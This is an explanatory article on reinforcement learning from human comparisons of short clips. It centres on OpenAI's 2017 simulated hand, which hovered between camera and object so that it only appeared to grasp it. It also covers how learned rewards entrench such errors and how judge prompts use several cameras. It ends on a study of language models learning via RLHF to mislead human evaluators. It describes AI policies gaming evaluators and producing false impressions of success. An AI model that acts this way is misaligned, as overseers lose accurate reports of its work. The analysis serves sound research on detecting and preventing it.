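# How policies trained on human comparisons of short video clips can look successful without succeeding

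## Learning a reward from comparisons of short clips

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, on people's judgments of its behavior. People watch pairs of short video clips of the agent and pick the clip in which it does better. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and the agent then trains to get high scores from that network. This lets people teach a task that they can recognize when they see it but could not write down as a formula. However, because the scores are based on what people could see in a second or two of video, behavior that only looks right can score as well as behavior that is right.

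In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward, with no human judging its behavior. Through trial and error, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to maximize its total reward over time. Today the policy is usually a neural network. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and it might learn the policy of heating whenever the room is colder than 70°F.

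The reward defines the task, so it has to be right. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard simulated walker, whose designers rewarded staying up and moving forward and subtracted a penalty for control effort. Other tasks are harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and it is not clear how to express either as a function of a robot's sensor readings. A designer can write an approximate reward, but the agent will then maximize it as written, often in ways the designer never wanted.

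OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes two ways of training a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended on height and on two further terms. They also trained a robot on about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Both robots flipped, but the researchers thought the one trained on comparisons did so more elegantly. Comparisons are appealing for this task because a person can judge a backflip at a glance. However, this is a single task judged by the method's inventors, so it is weak evidence about which approach is better in general.

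Demonstrations can also convey a task if someone can perform it, but few people can steer a many-jointed robot with a body unlike their own. A person can't provide all the rewards live either, because agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore used human judgments to fit a reward model, a network that assigns a reward to each step of behavior, and used it to compute the rewards for all that experience. They asked for comparisons because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. On the simulated robots, comparisons also produced much better results than numerical totals, even though the totals were exact.

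### The training loop

Before 2017, researchers had learned rewards from human preferences mostly in small problems or with hand-made features. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the idea work with deep neural networks. Lambert treats their paper as the primary reference for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers later applied to language models such as ChatGPT, where it is now one of several training stages. Current systems differ from the 2017 one in many details, but the original loop is still the simplest version. The best-known case of fooled labelers also comes from that project.

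Training begins with a policy network whose weights are random, so the robot flails and the game character wanders about. The first comparisons are between clips of this random behavior. They make up a quarter of all comparisons for the robots, and there are 500 of them for each of the Atari video games that served as the other test. From then on, three processes run at the same time without waiting for one another. In the first, the agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards. The second cuts pairs of clips out of the agent's recent behavior and sends them to a labeler. The third refits the reward model to the labeler's answers as they come in. The agent always trains on the current reward model, so an answer changes its rewards a little later, once the model has been refitted.

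People continue to label clips throughout training, but at a decreasing rate. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start instead, the agents moved on to behavior that the labels did not cover, and some of them ended up behaving bizarrely as judged by the true reward.

Labelers' time is scarce, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) points out that each answer carries at most one bit of information, so the choice of questions matters. The 2017 system keeps an ensemble of three reward models, fits each to its own random resample of the answers, and uses their average as the agent's reward. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show, uses each model to predict which clip the labeler would prefer, and shows the pairs on which the predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues called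 this a crude approximation and found that in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Zhou and Biyik nevertheless describe ensemble disagreement as the most common criterion of its kind. If all three models rate a behavior highly for the same wrong reason, their predictions match, and the system has no particular reason to show that behavior to a labeler again.

The labeler sees the two clips side by side and picks one of four answers: left is better, right is better, tie, or can't tell. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards "can't tell" answers. Most labelers in the main experiments were contractors who had read a short description of the task and knew nothing about the algorithm.

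The labeler watches a rendered video of each clip, but the learner stores the labeler's answer with the clip's observations and actions. For the simulated robots, these are numbers from the physics engine, such as positions and velocities, with no images. For Atari, the reward model does get images, four small successive frames at a time. The reward model may therefore have access to facts that the labeler never saw, but it can learn which facts are good only from the labeler's answers. The experiments also left out other hints about the task, such as the usual rule that an episode ends when the robot falls over.

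### From answers to rewards

Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues took theirs from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The predicted probability that the labeler prefers A is then

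P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

The predicted probability that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the difference between their summed rewards. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap in points between two players giving an estimate of who will win. If clip A has a summed reward of 2 and clip B a summed reward of 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Sums of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. The absolute level of the learned rewards is therefore arbitrary, and they are rescaled to a fixed mean and spread before the agent trains on them.

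Fitting means choosing the network's weights so that the answers people actually gave come out as probable as possible. The measure is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons in the collection:

loss = −Σ [μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A)]

Here μ(A) is 1 if the labeler chose A, 0 if the labeler chose B, and one half for a tie, and μ(B) is 1 − μ(A). In the example, an answer for A adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss, while an answer for B adds 1.31. Training on repeated answers for B would bring the two sums closer together and eventually make B's sum larger than A's.

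Labelers sometimes make mistakes, even when one clip is plainly better, but the formula alone gives such mistakes almost no probability. If the sums differ by 10, the chance of the unexpected answer is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake could greatly distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, picking either clip with equal probability. The probability in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.71, and the probability of choosing either clip never falls below 0.05.

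This correction accounts for random labeling errors, but not for errors that consistently go in the same direction. If labelers reliably prefer clips in which the agent fails but seems to succeed, their mistake is indistinguishable from a real preference in the training data, and fitting their answers more closely makes the reward model reward the failure more consistently.

A person's answer about a clip also doesn't show which moment in the clip was good. A summed reward of 2 over five steps could be 0.4 at each step, or 2 at the last step and 0 before that, and the loss is the same either way. Comparisons of many different clips narrow the possibilities, but the policy trains on the reward at each step, so any remaining ambiguity can affect it. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, regard this as a core limitation of existing methods and report better results when they update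 the policy on the value of whole clips. Yu and colleagues still present the formula and the loss as the widely used choice, alongside newer models that weight some steps more heavily or score the agent's decisions instead of its summed rewards.

### How little of the behavior anyone watches

The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took an average of three to five seconds for each comparison. The team used 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Each of these experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The backflip required 900 comparisons.

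The labelers saw very little of what the agents did during training. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, and its labelers saw 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the total. Christiano and colleagues give the share as less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, give it as around 0.1%. For the backflip, labelers saw 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which is 45 minutes of video from some 70 hours of practice, or roughly 1%. Nobody looked at the rest, so the agent's reward there depended entirely on how well the reward model extrapolated.

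Human comparisons were often enough to teach the tasks, as measured by the tasks' own scores, which the researchers hid from the agents. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari results were uneven. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat the same learning algorithm trained on the game's score, but in Q*bert the agent never got past the first level. The backflip had no score of its own, so the researchers could check the agent only by watching videos, which was also how they had trained it.

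Some later work uses fewer human comparisons. Taranovic and colleagues collected 500 per task from ten labelers for two simulated manipulation tasks. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a human teacher supplied 5 labels to teach a real robot arm to lift a banana and 10 to teach it to open a drawer, supplemented by 50 demonstrations per task and thousands of unlabeled pairs. With so few labels, a mistaken one has a greater effect.

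### What the labeler cannot see

Even a perfectly attentive labeler has to answer without knowing what happened before or after the clip. Each clip starts partway through the action, and the two clips in a pair almost never start from the same state, as Christiano and colleagues note. A robot that leans far forward in the last frame may be about to stride or about to fall. Longer clips would help, but each answer would take more of the labeler's time.

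The clips can also leave things out. In the pendulum task, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, the pole could end up off the side of the screen, so contractors were told to expect a lot of "can't tell" answers. This does little harm, because the labeler notices that something is missing and can decline to judge. Clips that look complete are more troublesome. OpenAI reported a robot hand that held its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it.

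Some quantities are not visible in video, such as torques, the twisting forces that a robot's motors apply at its joints. The standard versions of the robot tasks subtract a penalty for large torques from the reward. Two clips can look much alike even when the motors work far harder in one of them. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from their tasks because a human supervisor cannot see torques directly, which makes a reward that includes them a poor stand-in for human preferences. The learner had access to torque information, since the agent's actions in these tasks are the commands that set the torques, but no labeler's answer could depend on it. Removing the penalty made the test fair, because contractors could not be expected to teach what they could not see. On a physical robot, large torques use energy and wear out the joints, so engineers would have to add the penalty back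 by hand.

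## The simulated hand that appeared to grasp, and what one camera hides

In an OpenAI post of June 13, 2017, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray briefly describe a robot, shown in a short animation, as an example of how their method can produce policies that "trick the evaluators". The robot was supposed to grasp items, but it placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help labelers estimate depth, and they write that this addressed the problem.

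No other first-hand record of the case is known. The post doesn't give the number of training runs, the number of comparisons, the length of the clips, or the rate of successful grasps before or after the lines were added. It also doesn't say who the labelers were or how anyone noticed the problem. The accompanying paper by Christiano and colleagues doesn't mention the hand. Its simulated robots run, hop, swim, balance poles and reach, and the task closest to grasping requires an arm to bring a green dot near a red one. The case therefore shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does.

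### What later accounts added

The story has since been widely retold, with added details and sometimes without its source. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, wrote that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator" by hovering between the camera and the object. They credit the 2017 paper, which doesn't contain the case, even though two of them, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, co-wrote that paper. They also describe the animation, in which a simulated hand hovers near a yellow sphere on a platform while a red sphere floats above it. The "ball" in other versions probably comes from this animation, since the text of the post mentions only items and an object.

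*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) wrongly credits the experiment itself to Krakovna and colleagues, who had only retold it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites the right post but says the policy received high reward from human supervisors. In the published method, the reward comes from the reward model.

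*AI Deception* (2023) adds that human reviewers approved of the result and that the hand had never touched the ball. The post's remark about tricked evaluators implies the approval but not the lack of contact, because a hand can touch a ball without grasping it.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the most recent account in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes. They obtained new first-hand testimony for 16 of them but relied on the post for this one. They add that people watched from a single perspective, which is a fair reading of "the camera", and that the robot never learned the fine motor skills for handling objects, which is a guess. They also describe a person judging whether the robot was holding the object. Labelers actually compared clips, which is an easier test to pass because a hovering hand only has to look better than whatever is in the other clip.

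None of these accounts contains a number that the post lacks, so together they are still evidence of a single event.

### Why one picture cannot settle distance

A camera image records the direction of things and not their distance. In the standard model of perspective projection, a point that lies X meters to the side of the camera's axis and Z meters in front of the camera appears in the image at

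x = f · X / Z

where f is the focal length, here in pixels. Widths follow the same rule, so anything twice as wide and twice as far away covers the same stretch of the image. Take a gripper whose fingers are 3 cm apart, half a meter from the camera, and a ball 6 cm across at a distance of one meter. The ratios are 0.03/0.5 and 0.06/1, which are both 0.06. With a focal length of 800 pixels, the opening and the ball are each 48 pixels wide. The ball exactly fills the space between the fingers, although half a meter of air separates them.

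A labeler who knew the size of the gripper might notice in this example that the hand looks twice as large as it should. Smaller gaps between the hand and the ball are harder to notice. If the hand hovers 10 cm in front of the ball, 0.9 meters from the camera, it looks only 11% larger than it would at the ball, and fingers 5.4 cm apart line up exactly with the ball's edges. The labeler has a second or two to notice the difference in size on a moving hand. Seeing the hand cover part of the ball doesn't show whether the grasp is real, because the nearer finger also covers part of the ball in a real grasp.

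A side camera at right angles to the front camera makes the gap obvious, because distance from the front camera becomes sideways position in the side camera's image. If the side camera is also one meter from the scene and has the same focal length, the 10 cm gap is 80 pixels wide. As the angle between the cameras decreases, the visible gap shrinks roughly with the sine of that angle, to about 40 pixels at 30 degrees and about 14 at 10 degrees. A second camera mounted next to the first would therefore add little for a labeler who just looks at both pictures.

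A hand that seems to be at the ball in one image could be anywhere along the line from that camera through the ball. Lines from two well-separated cameras cross only at the ball, so a hand that looks right in both images has to be there. But it may not be holding the ball. If the fingers stop one millimeter short, the gap is less than one pixel wide in the side view.

The post doesn't explain how the white lines convey depth, but lines on a surface can mark distance from the camera. Suppose a level camera is half a meter above a flat floor. A mark on the floor at distance Z appears f × 0.5/Z pixels below the horizon. If a mark one meter away appears 400 pixels below the horizon, a mark at 0.9 meters appears 444 pixels below it. A labeler who can see which marks the hand and the ball are above can compare their distances. Because the hand is in the air, the labeler also needs something that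 ties it to the floor, such as a shadow or a vertical line, to tell which mark it is above.

### How training could lead to a hovering hand

OpenAI doesn't say how the policy came to hover. The explanation below is an inference from the training loop Christiano and colleagues used for their other robots, and it assumes the researchers trained the hand the same way.

At the start the arm moves at random. In most clips the hand is visibly away from the object, but in a few the hand happens to pass in front of the object. These overlaps should be far more common than chances to grasp, because an overlap only requires the hand to be on the camera's line of sight to the object, while a grasp also requires it to be at the right distance. For example, if overlaps were spread evenly over 50 cm of depth and a grasp were possible in only 5 cm of that, nine out of ten overlaps would be misses. A labeler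 who sees an overlap next to an obvious miss will sensibly pick the overlap.

The reward model is then fitted to these choices. If labelers prefer a hovering hand to an obvious miss nine times out of ten, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the summed reward of hovering ln 9, or about 2.2, above that of the miss. A real grasp that looks the same on screen has the same advantage over the miss. When labelers compare a grasp with a hover, they call it a tie or split evenly, and either response makes the two rewards more similar.

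If the reward model took its inputs from the physics engine, as in the published robot tasks, it may well have had the distance between the hand and the object. This would not have helped, because the labelers' answers depended on whether the hand was on the line between the object and the camera, not on that distance. A network can learn to reward that alignment from coordinates, without any information about the camera.

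Hovering is also much easier than grasping because it requires no contact or finger coordination. Suppose the robot succeeds in 80% of its attempts to hover and 10% of its attempts to grasp, and that failures of either kind look like obvious misses. Attempts to hover then earn an average reward 1.8 higher than a miss, and attempts to grasp earn 0.2 more than a miss. Training shifts the policy toward hovering, so the next clips show more of it, and the occasional real grasp gets no more votes than a hover.

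Labeling more clips from the same camera would not break this cycle, because the new labels would repeat any inaccuracy the camera causes. More labeling can correct faults that are visible on screen. For example, an agent that Christiano and colleagues trained to play Pong using only early labels sometimes avoided losing points without trying to score, which anyone watching later clips would have seen. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that more feedback can correct an agent that exploits inaccuracies in a reward model.

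The labelers may instead have seen the gap and still preferred the hovering hand because it was closer to the object than the alternative. Christiano and colleagues observed that labelers for the racing game Enduro tended to reward any progress toward passing other cars. If the same happened with the hand, the robot got stuck partway through the task without fooling anyone. OpenAI's wording suggests that labelers were fooled, since OpenAI wrote that the hand appeared to grasp and that such policies trick evaluators. Adding depth cues as a remedy doesn't show which explanation is right, because the cues would also help a labeler who was trying to reward progress.

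Neither explanation requires the robot to have any notion of a human observer. *AI Deception* counts the case as deception because it defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and it attributes the behavior to the structure of the training environment. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, more neutrally describe evaluators as misinterpreting the hand's movement, and study the general problem as "deceptive inflation". "Learned to fool" is acceptable shorthand if it means only that training favored behavior that fooled people.

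### Choosing the view

If the camera's position can determine what the robot learns, it is part of the task's definition and deserves as much care as the instructions. Designers can give the labeler more information about depth in at least four ways.

| What the labeler gets | What it reveals | What can still look right | Added labeling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth marks in a single view | Distance from the camera | Fingers around the object that don't grip it | Almost none |
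| A second fixed view from a wide angle | Gaps along the main camera's line of sight | A missing or weak grip, or anything that clutter hides from both cameras | Up to twice the viewing time |
| A view from the robot's wrist | The fingers and the object close up | An object that is centered but still out of reach | Up to twice the viewing time |
| A camera that the labeler can move | The scene from any angle the labeler tries | Faults visible only from angles nobody tries | Steering and replaying each clip |

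The times in the table are estimates, because Christiano and colleagues did not time labelers with more than one view. They did find that, beyond very short clips, evaluation time grew roughly in line with clip length, so watching a second view after the first should at most about double the time. At four seconds per comparison, 700 comparisons take 47 minutes, and the second view would bring the total to about an hour and a half. Showing both views at once should take less time. A movable camera could easily take more, since ten extra seconds per comparison would add almost two hours.

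In a simulator, researchers can store the positions of everything in the scene and later render the clip from any angle. They could render extra views only for comparisons that seem doubtful. With a physical robot, the extra cameras have to be in place when the robot moves.

Another option, without adding viewing time, would be to keep one view per comparison but choose the camera at random each time. From the front, labelers would split evenly between a hovering hand and a real grasp. From the side, they would nearly always choose the grasp. Overall, the grasp would win about 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward advantage of ln 3, or about 1.1, under the Bradley–Terry formula. The labels would be noisier, but they would favor the real grasp. This is only a calculation, and it assumes that the side view shows the difference clearly.

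### How robot researchers use several cameras

Robot systems in 2026 often have several cameras, and the judge is often a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers write instructions that specify what the model should check in each camera view.

*ARC* (2026) turns the side-camera argument into a rule. It uses one outside camera and one on the robot's wrist, and its prompt gives the outside view priority for judging distance. If that view shows a gap between the fingertips and the object, the gripper has not reached the object, however well centered it looks from the wrist. Under the prompt, a grasp counts only when the images show the object gripped by the fingers or hanging from the closed gripper.

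*CAPEX* (2026) restricts the wrist view differently. Its instructions treat the view as useful only when the target is in the frame and stands out from its background. If a single surface fills the frame, the model must use the outside views and measured numbers. When no camera shows the object, it counts as held if finger contact lasts and the gripper opening stays steady through a deliberate 5 cm lift.

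Measurements like this can catch errors that a picture misses. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a robot had to find a cube about 3 cm wide under one of four shuffled cups and pick it up. Success depended on the gripper's width after the grasp and the wrist camera's view of the object. The fingers should end up closer together when they close on nothing than when they close on a cube. But a policy that controls its own fingers and trains against this check could learn to stop them at the right width, so the measurement is safer to use for auditing the policy than for rewarding it.

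*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sets nearly the opposite rule for the wrist camera. Its system tests robot policies in generated video, using a network that predicts what the cameras would show after each action. A vision-language model, GPT-4o by default, views the result from two fixed outside cameras and a wrist camera and scores it from 0 to 5. The model's prompt makes the fixed views the primary reference, limits the wrist view to spotting errors in the generated video, and includes the instruction "Do NOT use the wrist view to infer task success."

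To measure the effect of this rule, they ranked eight policies by their scores and compared the ranking with one from tests on real robots. With the rule, the rank correlation was 0.970, where 1 means identical order. When they told the judge to use all three views equally, it fell to 0.862. The drop is noticeable, but with only eight policies, a single policy moving two or three places would cause a drop of roughly that size.

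The result shows that an additional view can make judgments worse, but not that wrist cameras are unreliable in general. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to visual errors in the generated video, which are most frequent in the wrist view because that camera moves quickly and is close to the point of contact. Real footage doesn't have these errors, so their rule and the one in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* can both be sensible.

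Their scoring guide also treats disagreement between views as a warning. If a fixed view shows the robot near the object but the wrist view doesn't show the object, the judge must record a failure of the video generator. In real footage, a similar disagreement could indicate a hovering hand. A system that learns from human comparisons could flag such clips for review, but someone would first have to establish what the wrist view shows during a normal grasp.

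Cameras affect how well a robot acts, separately from how well people can judge it. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller with some of its cameras switched off. Six runs succeeded without the head camera and three with only the right wrist camera, though according to the paper these counts do not explain the difference. In one successful run with only that wrist camera, the model used the right arm to look around for a corkscrew and then to watch the left hand grasp it. A labeler with a movable camera could also look around, but would have to suspect that something was out of sight.

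*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) sets more cautious rules for its automated critic, which may judge only what the images and transcript establish and may not assume a fixed number of cameras. A command to close the gripper, or the agent's own claim of success, does not count as visual proof. These rules can keep the critic from filling gaps with assumptions, but they cannot help when an image appears to show a grasp that never took place.

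None of these studies had people compare the same clips under different camera arrangements, so we can only infer the effect of a second view on human labelers from geometry, which gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The experiment would be fairly simple to run in a simulator. One group of labelers could see a single view, another the same view with depth lines, and a third two views, while the physics engine recorded which clips contained a real grasp. Researchers could then compare the groups' mistakes and time per answer.

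A simulator can check directly whether a grasp succeeded. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) randomizes the position of the outside camera and checks success in the physics engine, for example by measuring how high the object has risen. Vision-language models struggle to judge the same cluttered scenes from video. The 2017 hand was also simulated, so a similar check was possible in principle. It would have been useful for auditing the human labels, but using it as the reward would have defeated the purpose of learning from people.

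### Whether the white lines solved the problem

One could object that the case is a minor rendering fault, which the researchers fixed by drawing some lines. Casper and colleagues give this view some support. They use the hand to illustrate partial observability, meaning that the evaluator doesn't see everything relevant, and they class it as a tractable problem, which better methods can address without abandoning human feedback. The lines fit that description because the fix OpenAI reports changed the picture, not the learning algorithm.

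However, OpenAI claims only to have addressed "this particular problem", and gives no success rate. The fix also depended on somebody recognizing the failure. That was comparatively easy here, because everyone knows what a grasp is and the researchers could inspect the scene by other means. If the people checking the result had the same blind spot as the labelers, nobody would know that lines were needed. Casper and colleagues list people's vulnerability to being misled, and to having their evaluations gamed, as a separate and fundamental limitation.

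Preventing one behavior that only looks like a grasp also leaves others available. Ngo and colleagues warn that after penalizing misbehavior, supervisors may find it hard to tell whether a policy has improved or has learned to misbehave more subtly. They are describing future systems that know a lot about their own training, but a simple robot could also learn subtler misbehavior through trial and error. Once labelers can see depth, hovering far in front of the ball stops earning reward, and the next easiest behavior that looks like a grasp starts earning it instead.

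*AgentRoboCritic* asks its critic to distinguish several gripper failures, including fingers that close on nothing, a shallow pinch, an object lost at the start of the lift, and one that slips later while the robot carries it. A shallow pinch happens at the correct distance from the camera, so depth lines would not expose it, and a second camera might not either. It becomes obvious if the clip runs long enough to show the robot lifting its hand and leaving the object behind.

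## Fooling the labeler compared with other ways a learned reward goes wrong

A hovering hand and a shallow pinch can both earn reward because the clip doesn't show why they fail. Learned rewards also go wrong for reasons unrelated to what the labeler can see, and a better camera would not fix those problems.

A clip fools a labeler if they prefer it when watching the video but would not prefer it if they could see the full state of the scene, including the position of every object. The labeler's standards are the same in both cases, and only the information differs. People misjudge a few clips in any large set of comparisons, which does little harm by itself. These mistakes become a serious failure when training also makes the misleading clips more common.

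Whether a clip fools a labeler can depend on the other clip in the pair. Suppose a labeler prefers a hovering hand to a hand at the far end of the table. The hovering clip fooled them if they would call both clips equally bad after learning that the hand stopped 10 cm short, but not if they would still prefer it because the hand got closer. The same labeler might make a milder form of this error by calling the hovering hand and a real grasp a tie, an answer they would take back on seeing the gap.

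Three other problems can look similar from the outside, because the agent again scores well while doing the task badly.

| What goes wrong | Would the labeler answer differently on seeing everything? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The clip hides a failure | Yes, and nearly always in the same direction | More information about the scene |
| The labeler slips at random | Sometimes, in either direction | More answers |
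| The reward model extrapolates badly from correct answers | No | Answers about the agent's new behavior |
| The labeler misunderstands the task or wants something else | No | Clearer instructions, or a different labeler |

The agent's intentions are a separate matter, because an agent could fool a labeler with or without them.

### What more labels can fix

Random errors cancel out as answers accumulate. If labelers pick at random between two clips that a fully informed labeler would call equally bad, a split of 16 to 9 after 25 answers would be unremarkable, and the Bradley–Terry formula would turn it into a reward gap of ln(16/9), or about 0.6. After 2,500 answers, the typical error in the gap would be only 0.04. If one clip is better, random errors shrink its advantage but rarely reverse it.

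Now suppose that one of the clips is a look-alike, a failure that gives nearly the same picture as success, and the other is a visible miss. If 90% of labelers prefer the look-alike, as in the earlier example of the hovering hand, the average loss per comparison is

−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that a labeler picks the look-alike. The loss is lowest at p = 0.9, which gives the same reward gap as before, ln 9 or about 2.2. The correct gap is zero, since both clips are failures of equal value. With 100 answers the estimate is typically off from 2.2 by about 0.33, and with 10,000 answers by about 0.03. More labels therefore make the reward model more certain of the wrong number.

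Allowing for random errors makes this slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues assumed that labelers answer at random 10% of the time, so the reward model must fit the 90% figure as 0.9p + 0.05. That gives p = 0.944 and a gap of ln 17, or about 2.8. In effect, the correction counts half of the dissenting answers as random errors, even if they came from the labelers who noticed the space between the hand and the object.

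Lang and colleagues describe the same limit more generally. In their model, a labeler watches two clips and compares the return, or total reward, they expect from each behavior. If a given state always produces the same picture, unlimited comparisons are enough to recover this apparent return, up to a constant, whereas the true return could be recovered if the labeler saw everything.

### Pong, Q*bert and the hand

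The Pong agent that avoided losing points without trying to score did so because its reward model extrapolated badly. The reward model was fitted only to early labels and captured only part of the true reward, and the agent sometimes played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. Nothing suggests that the labels were wrong, and a lost point is easy to see in Pong. An agent early in training loses many points and wins few, so the reward model probably learned much more about losing than about winning from the early clips.

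Labeling during training fixes this. Once the agent returns most balls, labelers receive clips from long rallies. Occasionally the agent wins a point by chance, and a labeler prefers that clip to one that shows only more rallying. The reward model then learns to reward scoring, the agent scores more often, and later comparisons reinforce the reward for scoring.

With the hand, the same procedure can make the problem worse. If hovering has grown to 80% of clips and real grasps are at 2%, a randomly chosen pair contains one of each only about 3% of the time, or 22 times in 700 comparisons, and labelers can't see the difference even then. In 64% of pairs, both clips show hovering, and labelers will prefer the one that looks more like a grasp, so the reward model learns which details are convincing. If the agent's hovering improves until 97% of labelers prefer it to a visible miss, the reward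 gap between the two grows from 2.2 to 3.5. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the effect follows from how the system chooses and uses its clips.

Q*bert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes, is harder to classify. Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on synthetic answers, which a program computed from the game's true reward, so the clips' appearance could not affect them. In Q*bert, these agents eventually performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, while the agent trained on human answers never beat the first level. This suggests that the problem was the human answers, not the learning algorithm.

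Christiano and colleagues suspect that short Q*bert clips were confusing and hard to evaluate. For the Atari games in general, they also mention labeling mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and an uneven pace of labeling that left too many labels in narrow parts of the game. They don't report that labelers preferred failing clips because they thought the clips showed success, or that such clips became more common. On this evidence, the labelers were confused but not fooled. An agent learns little from confused labelers, who give ties, contradictory answers or "can't tell", but it can learn a lot of wrong behavior from labelers who are confident and mistaken.

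A labeler who misunderstood Pong could also have caused the endless volleys. Someone who thought the aim was to keep the ball in play would reward them even with the full state of the game in view, so a visual aid like the depth lines would not have helped. Just before describing the hand, OpenAI notes that people without a good grasp of a task may give less helpful feedback.

### Whether "trick" and "deceive" are the right words

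OpenAI's phrase "trick the evaluators" suggests a plan in everyday speech, but deception as defined in *AI Deception*, the 2023 survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, requires only the systematic production of false beliefs. Park and colleagues argue that it is hard to settle whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires. For managing risk, they think it matters more whether the behavior would count as deceptive in a human. Their definition still excludes accidents, because "systematic" means that the false beliefs must be connected to whatever the system's training promotes.

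Biology has a precedent for this usage. A harmless fly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds without knowing anything about them. The stripes evolved because flies that birds mistook for wasps left more offspring. Training selects for hovering in much the same way, if labelers really did mistake it for a grasp. A 2025 survey with the same main title, *AI Deception*, also bases its formal definition of deception on research into animal signals.

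The broad definition has the drawback of grouping very different cases together. Park and colleagues also discuss CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. CICERO agreed with the player controlling Germany to attack England, and then promised England protection. The survey recommends research on AI "lie detectors", which would compare a system's statements with its internal representation of the truth. These might help with CICERO, but not with a robot hand, because it makes no statements to check.

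Ward and colleagues (2023) developed a stricter account, which Lang and colleagues cite for adding intention to the definition. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains that, under this account, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make it willing to switch to another policy. The paper applies this test to a game in which a defender may be weak or strong and an attacker can't tell which. The defender's best policy is to stand its ground even when weak. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would choose the honest policy of retreating when weak, so it intends its bluff to prevent an attack.

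For the hand, the result of the test depends on whether the agent is the finished network or the training process. The finished network would presumably keep hovering even if every labeler already believed the grasp was real, or if nobody were watching. But if labelers approved of every clip equally, hovering would earn no extra reward and nothing in training would favor it. The paper treats a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions had different effects. This fits the training process better than a network with fixed weights. Even if the training process passes the test, it would be misleading to say that the robot meant to deceive anyone.

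Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, defines strategic deception as "attempting" to systematically cause false beliefs to achieve some outcome. Nothing known about the hand suggests such an attempt. One could test for it by moving the camera after training and giving the policy the camera's new position. If the hand had only learned a rewarding position, it would stay in line with the old camera position and the new view would show the gap between the hand and the object, whereas a system that took its observer into account would move to hide the gap again.

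"Trick" is therefore as acceptable as "fool". "Deceive" is also acceptable under the 2023 survey's definition, but a writer who uses it should say which definition applies.

### The closest measurement with human judges

OpenAI published no error rates for the hand, so the best measurement of this kind of failure comes from language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how well people could judge a model's output before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed all the tests for the problem (34 on average).

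For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' responses. Because they had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, they watched how people checked code. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

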